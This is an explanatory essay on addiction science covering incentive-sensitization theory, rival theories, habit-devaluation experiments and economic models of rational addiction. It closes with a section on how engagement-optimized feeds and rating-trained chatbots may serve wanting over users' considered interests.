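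The human evidence is thinner. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) reports that fairly low oral doses of amphetamine can sensitize people with no history of drug use. Among non-dependent cocaine users, a sniffed dose released more dopamine in those who had used more cocaine over their lives. But this is a correlation, and people whose dopamine systems responded strongly from the start may have gone on to use more cocaine. Many brain scans show that people with addictions respond unusually strongly to drug cues, but most of these scans measure blood oxygen, from which researchers can only infer dopamine release.

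Studies of rats give good evidence that sensitization lasts for months or years. For people, Robinson and Berridge mainly cite a scanning study of healthy men, so the evidence that sensitization lasts for years in addicted people is less direct. The theory does fit the observation that drug craving can be stronger after a month without the drug than in the first few days, when withdrawal is at its worst.

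The setting also matters. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving on a long flight until it is nearly over and they can soon smoke. Researchers found a sensitized dopamine response in cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment, but not in another study without that equipment. Robinson and Berridge use such findings to explain why laboratory studies sometimes fail to detect sensitization. They may well be right, but if any negative result can be attributed to the wrong setting or to testing too early, no result will count against the theory. Researchers should therefore say in advance when and where they expect the effect.

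### Wanting can grow without liking falling

The premise that dopamine produces wanting but not liking rests largely on the taste experiments, and drug euphoria seemed hard to reconcile with it. Berridge and Robinson cite studies in which reducing dopamine transmission did not lower people's pleasure ratings for cocaine or amphetamine, even when it made them want less of the drug. If dopamine caused the pleasure, sensitization should also let people get the same enjoyment from a smaller dose, but addiction is not thought to work that way.

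Robinson and Berridge say their theory never required people to enjoy their drugs less as they become addicted, though critics often assume it does. The philosopher Hanna Pickard objected that the few human studies of lost pleasure do not seem to support such a decline, and Robinson and Berridge agree with her about the evidence. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking falling. They drew it that way to accommodate the many researchers who believed that people raise their doses to make up for lost pleasure. People might also raise their doses because they have become tolerant to the drug's unpleasant or disabling effects.

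The best human evidence on this point comes from a ten-year study of drinkers by King and colleagues. Participants who developed alcohol use disorder, the medical term for problem drinking, including addiction, reported wanting alcohol more over the years, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

Alcohol researchers often collect such ratings in the laboratory rather than from people's memories of drinking. *The role of alcohol response phenotypes* describes an experiment in which 208 heavier drinkers and 86 light drinkers each had alcohol in one session and a placebo in another, without knowing which was which. The experimenters told them that the drink might contain a stimulant, a sedative, alcohol or a placebo. The participants then rated their responses over the next two hours. Hiding the contents makes participants less likely to report only what they expect alcohol to do.

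The ten-year result is what the theory predicts, but a rating of wanting can include a considered desire as well as an urge. Liking that starts near the top of a scale also has little room to rise, so the ratings might miss a small increase. The ratings are still good evidence that people can become addicted to alcohol while they still enjoy it.

People can also pursue a drug without noticing any pleasure or desire. The cocaine users who kept pressing for a dose too small to feel often insisted that they had been trying both buttons equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a very small dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but they would not work for a real placebo. Robinson and Berridge interpret both results as wanting without conscious pleasure. But liking, as they define it, need not be conscious, so the users' reports cannot rule out liking that they did not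 notice.

### Parkinson's patients with new urges

Parkinson's patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Treatment can reverse this. For some patients it includes dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45% of medicated patients may develop strong new urges, which in some lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex.

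Other patients crave levodopa itself. They take far more than their doctors have prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Studies have found that the craving can continue, and even intensify, just after a dose, which is hard to explain as an attempt to escape withdrawal. Doctors had earlier thought that these patients craved the drug only as it wore off. They do not necessarily like levodopa more than other patients do. The amount of dopamine the drug released in their brains correlated with how compulsively they said they wanted it, but not with how much they liked it.

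This is some of the most persuasive human evidence for the theory, because the urges appear after a treatment that acts on dopamine, but it does not establish every step. The 45% figure is the highest estimate and includes people who have strong urges but no addiction. Each day's dose of an agonist might also create urges directly, without lasting sensitization. Brain scans give some support to sensitization, since levodopa released more dopamine in patients with behavioural addictions than in other patients while they looked at pictures related to their addiction. But the comparison of wanting with liking concerns levodopa, so it does not show whether the patients who gamble also enjoy gambling more.

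### Rats that returned to a painful rod

Most addictive drugs give at least some pleasure, so it is hard to tell from drug use whether an animal can want something it doesn't like at all. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tested this with a metal rod that gave rats a painful electric shock. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala sensitive to light, so a laser could activate them through an optic fibre. The laser came on whenever a rat moved within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats received the same laser light, but their neurons did not respond to it.

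The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Most of them also kicked bedding towards it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats kept coming back, and received an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. They flinched at each shock but soon returned to sniff the rod, and about two thirds nibbled or chewed it. When the experimenters put a large block in the way, these rats climbed over it about five times in 15 minutes. They also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod.

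The rats do not seem to have put up with the shocks just to get the laser. Only seven of 29 rats worked much for the laser alone, and a similar rod that triggered the laser without giving shocks did not attract them. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and compared the rats that would work for the laser with those that would not. Both groups took many shocks, with no statistically significant difference between them. On average, stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day and control rats fewer than two. Any rat could have had the laser without pain by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did.

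The stimulation might also have dulled the pain. Warlow and colleagues accept that it may have done so in the mouths of a few rats, but the flinching suggests that the shocks still hurt. In a different test, with inescapable shocks to the feet, the same stimulation made rats freeze more at the warning sound. A painkiller should have made them freeze less. The test also shows that the stimulation can strengthen fear as well as make things attractive.

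The experiments give strong evidence that an animal can want an object that causes it pain and gives it no apparent pleasure. They do not show that the rats wanted pain. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the rod attracted the rats and the shocks did not, because some rats held back a paw as if to avoid a shock. The experimenters also did not measure liking for the rod directly, but inferred that the rats did not like it from their flinching and from an earlier finding that this stimulation did not increase pleasure reactions to sugar.

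The rats' attraction to the rod differs from human addiction because it did not come from taking a drug and it depended on the laser. When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off, the rats took only two or three shocks, and when they turned it back on, the number rose to about 11. A person with an addiction, by contrast, can relapse months after the last dose. A closer parallel is another experiment by Warlow and colleagues, in which rats could choose between sugar and cocaine. Pairing the laser with either one made rats choose it about 87% of the time, while control rats chose the two about equally. So the brain can produce intense wanting for one thing without liking it more, but showing that drugs cause this in people requires other evidence. Both rod experiments also come from Berridge's laboratory, and a replication elsewhere would make them more convincing.

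### Whether the theory fits opioids

Most of the early evidence for the theory came from cocaine and amphetamine, which act directly on dopamine. Some researchers doubt that the theory applies to heroin and other opioids. In two studies, heroin or a similar opioid caused no detectable dopamine release in people who had used heroin for about ten years, although in one study the heroin produced a euphoric high. Heroin cues did not release detectable dopamine either. Users also tend to prefer opioids at home and cocaine in more stimulating places, which some critics take as evidence that the two addictions work differently.

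In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) answer that it can. They accept the difference in settings but argue that it does not explain why only some users develop persistent urges. They also point out that the people in the two heroin studies were taking methadone, an opioid used in treatment, and had taken their last dose only 24 hours before the scan. Tolerance could have hidden any sensitization. Two other studies did detect dopamine release after people took an opioid. In one, which tested former opioid users who were not dependent, morphine changed the scan signal by 8–9%. This may reflect a large release, because in earlier research it took about a fivefold rise in dopamine to change the signal by 10%.

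This answers the claim that opioids never release dopamine in people. But none of these scans shows the increased dopamine response that the theory predicts in people addicted to opioids. Robinson and Berridge themselves describe the human evidence as scant and somewhat contradictory. The evidence on cues is stronger. Many studies find that opioid cues cause craving and activate reward areas in users' brains, and in one of them changes in craving correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens.

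The scans suggest that heroin can cause euphoria without much dopamine release. If so, dopamine is probably not what makes heroin pleasant, which supports the theory. But it is then less clear how heroin would sensitize the dopamine system, as the theory says it does. The theory could well be right about opioids, but the case is weaker than it is for cocaine.

### Withdrawal, low dopamine and weak self-control

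The theory's main traditional rival is the view that addicted people take drugs to relieve distress. Solomon and Corbit's 1974 opponent-process theory explains how this might develop. A drug causes pleasure, and the body responds with an unpleasant counter-reaction that grows with repeated use and outlasts the drug.

For example, suppose the drug's pleasure is worth 5 and the counter-reaction is worth −1 at first, so the user goes from 0 to 4. Months later the pleasure is still 5, but the counter-reaction has grown to −4 and is already present before the next dose, so the drug takes the user from −4 to 1. The high has shrunk from 4 to 1, but the improvement has grown from 4 to 5, so the user has more reason to take the drug. This would explain tolerance, withdrawal and growing use without sensitized wanting.

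Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve distress. But they object that if this explained addiction, relieving the distress should end it, and often it doesn't. In a study of people who took high doses of cocaine, withdrawal was modest and short, and the researchers found no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Many people with alcohol use disorder also still enjoy drinking. In *Drinking motives among patients with alcohol use disorder*, patients rated drinking for its enjoyable effects above drinking to cope throughout a two-year study. But these patients had little anxiety or depression, so relief may matter more to others. People can also be mistaken about why they drink.

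Researchers similarly disagree about the brain chemistry of distress. George Koob and colleagues attribute the counter-reaction to a stress chemical called corticotropin-releasing factor. But in rats, food also releases it, and raising its activity in some brain areas can make them pursue rewards more. If anything, those rats seek out the stimulation, so it is apparently not unpleasant. Withdrawal may therefore lead to drug use both by making people feel bad and by making drug cues more attractive, much as hunger does with food cues.

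Other researchers argue that addicted people have too little dopamine activity, which dulls their pleasures and leads them to seek stronger ones. Some scans show that addicted people have fewer of one type of dopamine receptor, or release less dopamine when they take a drug. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could have caused the loss of receptors, and that not every study finds it. The weaker dopamine response is also usually to the drug, not to its cues. The same person might respond weakly to a dose of cocaine and strongly to the sight of it. If so, both sides could be right about their measurements, but a weak response to the drug would not explain the strong pull of the cue.

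Impaired self-control is easier to combine with the theory. Robinson and Berridge have long accepted that drugs can damage the frontal areas of the brain involved in judgement, or that these areas may work poorly before someone starts taking drugs. They regard sensitized wanting as the source of the urge and poor self-control as a reason that people fail to resist it. (They give a similar answer to habit theories, which explain drug use as an automatic response, since people often have to improvise to get drugs.)

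Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, call incentive-sensitization theory "useful, but incomplete" because it says little about what normally limits motivation. When something blocks a person's goal, frustration first makes her try harder and eventually makes her give up. They suggest that some addicted people still feel frustration, but it no longer makes them give up. As evidence, they cite a report that about 30% of property offenders in state prisons said they had offended to get money for drugs. But as they acknowledge, strong motivation alone could explain this, and nobody has yet tested directly whether drug use weakens the effect of frustration.

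The two explanations make different predictions. If the problem is too much wanting, drug cues should attract an addicted person unusually strongly even when the drug is easy to get. If the problem is only that frustration fails to stop her, she should behave much like other users until something obstructs her. The strong responses to cues favour the first explanation, but a person could easily have both problems.

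### Whether addiction is compulsive

Some philosophers and psychologists, including Pickard, argue that taking drugs is a choice like other choices, even for people with addictions. Good evidence supports this view, since addicted people can often resist for a while, choose when to take a drug, and respond to rewards and threats. Some economists go further and treat addiction as a rational plan.

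Robinson and Berridge agree that addicted people are not compelled in Aristotle's sense, in which a person contributes nothing, like someone carried off by a strong wind. But they think a very strong desire can compel people in another way, by affecting the choice itself. They compare this to starvation. Starving people think and dream about food and find it almost impossible to ignore, although they still choose to eat it. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, also crave food constantly, even though they are obese.

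They also point out that someone trying to quit has to resist again and again, while a single failure can start a relapse. Suppose a person has a 99% chance of resisting each temptation, independently of the others. Her chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If she has a 95% chance each time, it falls to less than 1%. So a person can resist nearly every temptation and still be likely to relapse.

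But the same calculation applies to someone trying to give up biscuits, so it does not show that addiction is compulsive. Addiction would differ in how strong the desire is and how little it responds to the person's own judgement. Once both sides accept that addicted people respond to incentives but face unusually strong urges, much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "compulsive". The evidence supports neither the view that addicted people have no control nor the view that stopping is as easy for them as for anyone else.

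### How addiction changes wanting and liking

In addiction, wanting for the drug usually rises while liking stays about the same. The drinkers in the ten-year study fit this pattern. Sometimes wanting rises while liking falls, as in people who say they still crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure. Robinson and Berridge suspect that some addicted people enjoy their drug as much as ever, others slightly less and a few hardly at all, but they don't say how many people are in each group. Withdrawal may temporarily raise both wanting and liking, as hunger does for food.

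The pleasure lost when wanting and liking separate is only part of the harm. Suppose someone wants and likes an evening with friends at 6, and drinking alone at 5. If addiction raises her wanting for drinking to 9 and leaves her liking at 5, she drinks alone and loses one unit of pleasure. But if she had wanted and liked drinking at 7 from the start, she would have chosen it anyway, and the rise in wanting to 9 would not reduce her pleasure that evening. It can still do her serious harm if she later decides that she should stop for her health or her family, because a reason that might have been enough to stop her when her wanting was 7 might not be enough at 9.

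## Habit formation

A habit is an action that is triggered by its usual situation and persists when its outcome has lost its value. For example, someone who has moved the kitchen bin may keep dropping teabags where it used to stand. She neither wants nor enjoys having a teabag on the floor, but standing in the kitchen with a wet teabag is enough to trigger the old movement.

Habit is thus separate from both wanting and liking, and it can reduce an agent's pleasure even when those two match. Suppose an agent's wanting and liking are both 6 for music and both 2 for scrolling. If habit makes it scroll anyway, it gets 2 units of pleasure instead of 6. Making it want music more would help only if the stronger desire interrupted the habit.

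### The devaluation test

People and animals repeat many actions because they still want the results, so repetition alone does not show that an action is a habit. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised a test to tell the difference. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe its steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
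2. Away from the lever, the experimenters reduce the value of the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing.
4. The experimenters compare how much it presses with how much rats press for a food that is still worth having.

The lever delivers nothing in the third step so that the rat cannot learn about the pellets' new value during the test. To press less, it has to remember that the lever brought pellets and consider what they are worth to it now. Rats with moderate training do press less, but rats with much longer training keep pressing. Researchers conclude that, after the longer training, the lever and its surroundings trigger the action directly.

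Letting a rat eat its fill should reduce both wanting and liking. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a procedure in which rats have unlimited pellets for an hour before the test, which temporarily makes that food less pleasant and less preferred. Using illness to put a rat off sugar can give a misleading result. The taste aversion experiments showed that a rat may keep pressing for sugar only because it has not yet found out that it no longer likes it.

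Habits can form quickly in rats. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes 13 rats that pressed a lever for sugar water or grain pellets. Each trial began when the lever slid into the cage. After one session, the rats pressed less if they had just had their fill of the reward. After six sessions, having their fill no longer reduced their pressing.

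But other rats do not form a habit even after far more practice. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions and still pressed less when they had just had alcohol. This may be because they got alcohol after a varying number of presses. De Wit and colleagues note that animals become insensitive to a reward's current value more readily when rewards depend on the passage of time. Whether an action becomes a habit therefore depends on more than the amount of practice.

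### Stale popcorn at the cinema

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, ran a similar test on people. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema popcorn, some of it an hour old and some a week old, and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Participants then rated the popcorn and said how often they ate it at the cinema. The stale popcorn scored 2.6 on a seven-point scale and the fresh 3.5. People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did.

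People with weak habits ate much less stale popcorn than fresh, a difference of about 30% of a box. People with strong habits ate about 63% of the box, with no statistically significant difference between fresh and stale, though the estimate was about 10 points lower for stale popcorn. That difference may well have been due to chance, since in a second study, people with strong habits who ate with their usual hand ate slightly more stale popcorn than fresh.

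Neal and colleagues then looked for ways to interrupt the habit. When another 60 people watched music videos in a meeting room near the cinema, even those with strong cinema habits ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. In the second study, which had 89 participants, the popcorn box had a handle that left only one hand free for eating. When participants had to eat with their non-dominant hand, those with strong habits ate about 13 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

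Wanting does not seem to explain why staleness began to matter when people ate with the wrong hand. A cinema could make popcorn attractive to people who don't like how it tastes, which might explain the first result, but it should have this effect whichever hand they use. The nuisance of using the wrong hand doesn't explain the change either, because it is the same with fresh popcorn.

*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests another explanation. Regular popcorn eaters may feel that a film is incomplete without popcorn and tolerate the taste for the sake of the experience. Their eating would then still serve a goal other than taste. The hand result counts against this explanation too, because eating with either hand would complete the experience equally well. However, that result was borderline (p = 0.06), and Neal and colleagues compared people whose habits already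 differed and who may have differed in other ways. The study makes it likely that some of the eating was habitual, but it needs a larger replication.

### Failed attempts to create habits in people

Regular cinema-goers have had years to form their habits. To show that repetition causes a habit, experimenters have to create one, which has proved surprisingly difficult. Tricomi and colleagues reported succeeding in 2009 with volunteers who pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing.

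De Wit and colleagues failed to get this result in five experiments, two of them close replications of Tricomi's. In the New York replication, 33 people trained for one day and pressed about 1,900 times on average, while 31 people trained for three days and pressed about 8,600 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of. In another experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. After the experimenters disconnected one electrode, responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74%, and responses to the other warning fell by 2%. Students who had 33 practice trials per warning were not reliably less flexible than students who had two per warning.

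Later studies by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues also found no effect of longer training. But most people in both groups hardly changed their behaviour, and the researchers suggested that the task creates habits so effectively that one day is enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants who are full know they can take the sweets home, and others may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* similarly argues that a full stomach removes only one of a person's possible reasons for eating popcorn.

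To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money. Their 107 participants earned pictures of gold and diamonds, each worth the same amount, and then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. People trained for one day and people trained for three both sharply reduced their presses for it. A statistical analysis put 36 people in a less responsive group, including 24 of the 55 trained for one day but only 12 of the 52 trained for three. Habit formation predicts the opposite. People in this group also rated the costly outcome as more pleasant than other participants did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the warning.

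The ratings correlated modestly with the change in pressing (0.32), so misunderstanding may not account for everyone who kept pressing. But the misunderstanding undermines the claim that most people had formed a habit in a day. In any devaluation test, researchers cannot tell a habit from an ordinary desire unless they check that the person no longer wants the outcome.

In the other standard test, experimenters change the rules so that responding prevents the reward, and see whether people stop. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found that this test did not detect habits created by training either.

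People may form habits in these experiments but override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite studies in which people made the old, practised response when forced to answer very quickly, and the correct one when they had longer. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) similarly conclude from data on slips of action that habitual responses come to mind whatever people's goals are, though people can also perform them in pursuit of a goal. This would explain why habits are easier to find in a dark cinema than in a laboratory task that demands attention, and it makes the failures less damaging to the idea of habit. But people can clearly still override a response after practising it for several days.

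### Whether addiction is a habit

The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins hold that people first use a drug for its effects, and that this use becomes a habit as addiction develops. In their account, control of the behaviour passes to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the neostriatum, which is involved in practised sequences of movement. The person then seeks the drug automatically, even if it is no longer worth having.

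Habit explains some drug use. Robinson and Berridge quote the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie had always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so this time without noticing. But this kind of habit takes over when a person is not paying attention, whereas people with addictions often take a drug while thinking about little else.

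Robinson and Berridge's main objection is that many researchers use the devaluation test to label any action that persists after its outcome is devalued a habit, which defines habit by a lack of sensitivity to the outcome's value. A strong pull towards a drug or its cues could also keep someone pursuing the drug after it has lost its value. The rats that kept returning to a painful rod are an extreme example of such a pull.

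Studies of rats that approach food cues support this objection. According to *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, earlier experiments found that rats attracted to a lever that signalled food kept approaching it after they had eaten their fill. These rats get food whether or not they touch the lever, so their behaviour need not be a practised way of earning food. Rats that went to the food tray instead did respond to devaluation, even after extended training, although the researchers had predicted that extended training would end this response.

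The brain evidence is also ambiguous, because activity in the dorsolateral striatum could reflect a habit, wanting or both. Robinson and Berridge report that rodents will work for stimulation of this area, and that opioid or dopamine drugs there make reward cues more attractive. In people addicted to cocaine, seeing cocaine cues releases dopamine there, and people with a larger release report stronger craving.

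Everitt and colleagues add that addictive habits have a "Must Do!" quality that ordinary habits lack. Robinson and Berridge reply that if this means an intense desire to take the drug, the explanation now relies on wanting rather than habit. Robbins disagrees, and compares the feeling to the urges of people with Tourette's syndrome, which he thinks are probably not motivated. Other habit theorists suggest that people find it distressing not to perform the usual action, and take the drug to end the distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that people may want the action itself, such as lighting and holding a cigarette, as well as the nicotine. Both sides accept that there is an urge to act, but they disagree about whether it is a kind of wanting.

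Habit is worst at explaining how people get a drug. A person may have to raise money, find a new dealer when the old one disappears, and negotiate a price, and no practised movement will do all that. The rats in the rod experiment likewise climbed over an obstacle they had not met before. A habit supplies only the old route to a thing, so finding a new one is good evidence of wanting it. But habit could still explain when and how a person lights a cigarette that is already in the house.

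Experiments with drugs have not settled how much each contributes. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports that cocaine made rats both more motivated by reward cues and more habitual in pressing a lever for food. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats chose between two levers that earned different foods. When one food was devalued, rats that had received cocaine pressed less for it, just as other rats did. Cocaine therefore does not simply abolish an animal's ability to act on an outcome's value.

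People with addictions do worse than others on some devaluation tests. De Wit and colleagues point out that this could mean either stronger habits or a weaker ability to act on goals. Since longer training does not make healthy people perform worse on such tests, they think the second explanation is more likely. If so, these results are poor evidence that addiction consists of overlearned habits.

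### When continuing to use is rational

Economists use "habit" in a different sense, in which past use of a thing increases present use, whether or not the person acts automatically. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions usually result from a consistent plan to get the most well-being over time. Their model keeps track of a stock of past use, S:

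change in S = present use − d × S

Here d is the share of the stock that fades in each period. For a harmful addiction, a larger S lowers the well-being a person gets from the same amount of the drug (tolerance) and leads her to use more (reinforcement). Because a person who plans ahead also weighs the future harm from using now, reinforcement occurs only if past use raises the benefit of using now by more than it raises that harm.

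An invented case shows how both effects can occur together. Using the drug yields a well-being of 4 − S, and abstaining yields −3S:

| Past use (S) | Well-being if using | Well-being if abstaining | Gain from using |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | −6 | 8 |

As S goes from 0 to 2, the user's well-being falls from 4 to 2, but the gain from using rises from 4 to 8, much as in opponent-process theory.

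She was nevertheless right to start using the drug and is right to continue. Suppose each day of use raises S by 1, up to a limit of 2, and each day without the drug lowers it by 1. If she uses every day, her well-being is 4 on the first day, 3 on the second, and 2 on every later day, whereas a person who never uses gets 0 every day. If she stops when S is 2, she gets −6 and −3 on the next two days and 0 after that.

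The answer changes if S can rise further. Suppose the limit is 5 and she can only use every day or never. Daily use yields 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, then −1 every day after that. The total reaches 10 after five days, falls back to 0 after 15 and is negative from then on. If she gives all days equal weight and expects to live for years, she should never start. If she cares mainly about this week, she will start, and Becker and Murphy would still call her rational. They describe their concept of rationality as weak because it lets a person discount the future heavily, and they acknowledge that some economists and philosophers would not accept this. Their claim that addicts make no mistake therefore depends on accepting how much weight each addict gives to the future.

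Critics objected that Becker and Murphy's model implies addicts are happy, when real ones are often miserable. Becker and Murphy answered that people often become addicted because of a divorce, a death or another misfortune, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain why so many addicts want to stop but fail to.

The model predicts that people will use less of an addictive drug now if they expect its price to rise later. According to *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, earlier evidence for this was fragile, but a better test supports it. Cigarette consumption fell after American states passed cigarette taxes but before the taxes took effect, so smokers evidently look ahead. But a smoker who expects to give in to temptation later also has a reason to cut down before the price rises, so looking ahead does not show that she is following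 a plan she approves of.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a model that allows for such failures. In their model, a person normally chooses in line with her interests, but a cue can put her into a "hot" state in which she takes the drug regardless of her interests. Past use makes the hot state more likely. She knows about the risk and can reduce it, for example by avoiding places where she used to take the drug.

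Suppose a drinker's well-being is 3 on an evening without alcohol and 1 on an evening with it. If she walks home past her old bar, there is a 30% chance that seeing it will trigger her to drink, so her expected well-being is 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4. A longer route lowers her well-being by 0.4 because it is inconvenient, but it cuts the chance of drinking to 5%. Her expected well-being is then 3 − 0.4 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.5, so she should take the longer route. In Becker and Murphy's model, she would have no reason to avoid the bar just to stop herself from drinking, because she would drink only when drinking was best for her.

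The models therefore differ on what drug use reveals. Becker and Murphy take it to show that the person is better off using than stopping, by her own standards. This implies taxing addictive goods only for the harm they do to others. Bernheim and Rangel take some use to show only that she met a cue. Their model better fits the evidence on cues and craving, and the fact that some people pay for help to stop. It applies equally well whether the cue triggers wanting or a habit, since either can lead to use against the person's interests.

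A devaluation test would also distinguish the two models. An agent in Becker and Murphy's model would stop using as soon as using became worse than abstaining, so it has no habit in the psychologists' sense. An agent in Bernheim and Rangel's hot state would keep using even then.

### Habits formed on purpose

People also try to form habits deliberately, as when someone decides to run before breakfast until she no longer has to think about it. Neal and colleagues describe an experiment in which habitual runners saw words for places where they ran, such as "gym" or "forest", too briefly to notice them. These words made running come to mind more readily, but words related to their goals for running did not. Someone with an established habit may therefore need less motivation to set off.

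Sometimes she comes to enjoy running. Becker and Murphy count jogging among "beneficial" addictions, in which past use raises well-being. Suppose a week of running yields S − 2 and a week of staying in bed yields 0, where S starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each week of running, up to a limit of 5. Her weekly results from running are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and then 3 from the sixth week onwards, so she has made up her early losses by the end of the fifth week. A patient person will start running but an impatient one may not, so Becker and Murphy expect joggers to care more about the future than drug addicts do.

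In this case she comes to enjoy the routine, as people do with an acquired taste. If she also comes to want it more, the change is coupled, and she no longer depends on habit to get her out of the house.

But repetition does not guarantee enjoyment. If every run still yields −2, the habit will get her to run without making the run more pleasant. It may still be worth having. If she judges that each run does her health 3 units of good, she gains 1 overall, and she can endorse the routine out of a considered desire to be healthy, even if she never looks forward to it.

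A habit of this kind is less secure than a pleasure because it depends on its situation. Neal and colleagues cite studies in which people, whatever their goals, kept up their habits only as long as they lived in the same place. Moving house can rid someone of the habit of snacking in the evening, but it can also end her habit of running in the morning. If she never came to enjoy running, she will have to start again with only her reasons for running to motivate her.

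The habit can also outlast those reasons. If she injures her knee and each run now does her 5 units of harm, she may decide at once to stop running but still find herself tying her shoes at seven the next morning. Since deciding may not be enough, she would do better to change the situation, for instance by putting the shoes in a cupboard.

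## Social media feeds and companion chatbots

A social media feed changes in response to its users, unlike a cigarette, which stays the same however the smoker reacts. The platform's software predicts how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over each post. It combines these predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then records the user's behaviour, which researchers call engagement, and uses it to adjust its predictions.

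Engagement is better evidence of wanting than of liking. Suppose a video of two people arguing scores 7 for how much a person wants to watch it and 3 for how much she likes it, while a cookery video scores 5 for wanting and 6 for liking. She will usually open the argument, and software that learns only from what she opens will offer her more arguments, even if nobody at the company intends this.

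Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. A rating reflects liking more closely than a click does. But these ratings usually come from single, brief conversations, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Training on such ratings may give a chatbot a manner that people enjoy on the first day but are tired of by the fourth week.

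### A user with two sets of preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a company tries to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user two sets of preferences. "System 1" reacts to the item on the screen and can make her continue to the next one. "System 2" looks ahead, decides whether to open the app, and represents what she wants on reflection. The model does not specify what makes System 1 react, so System 1 could stand for wanting or for automatic action. System 2's preferences are closer to considered desires than to liking.

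A visit to the app works like this:

1. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to the user on average. It also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.
2. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 is still interested.
3. Each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.
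4. Once system 2 has lost interest, she leaves at the first item that does not appeal to system 1.

On average, system 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items, and system 1 then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p). Each of those extra items costs her W and gives her nothing. So:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be below zero, she does not open the app. The table shows an invented case with v = 2 and W = 1.

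| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| So moreish that she stays away | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

When the content holds a user's interest for longer, she views eight items and gains a net value of 8. When the content is more moreish instead (p = 0.8), she also views eight items but gains nothing. A company that counts only items viewed cannot tell the two cases apart, and in the second case, making the content slightly more moreish causes her to stop using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes viewing always leaves the user with a net value of zero. This could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

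But moreish content may also be better content. Suppose v is 2 + p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the user views five items instead of four, and her net value rises from 4 to 5. When p is 0.75, she views seven items and her net value falls back to 4. When p is about 0.88, she views between 11 and 12 items and her net value is zero. Engagement and net value rise together at first, but then net value falls while engagement keeps rising, and viewing figures alone do not show where the fall begins.

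The model is theoretical and contains no data about real users. It keeps p fixed, so it cannot represent a user whose attraction to the app grows, as incentive sensitization would predict. It also assumes that the user can estimate what an average visit is worth to her, which experiments on phone use make doubtful.

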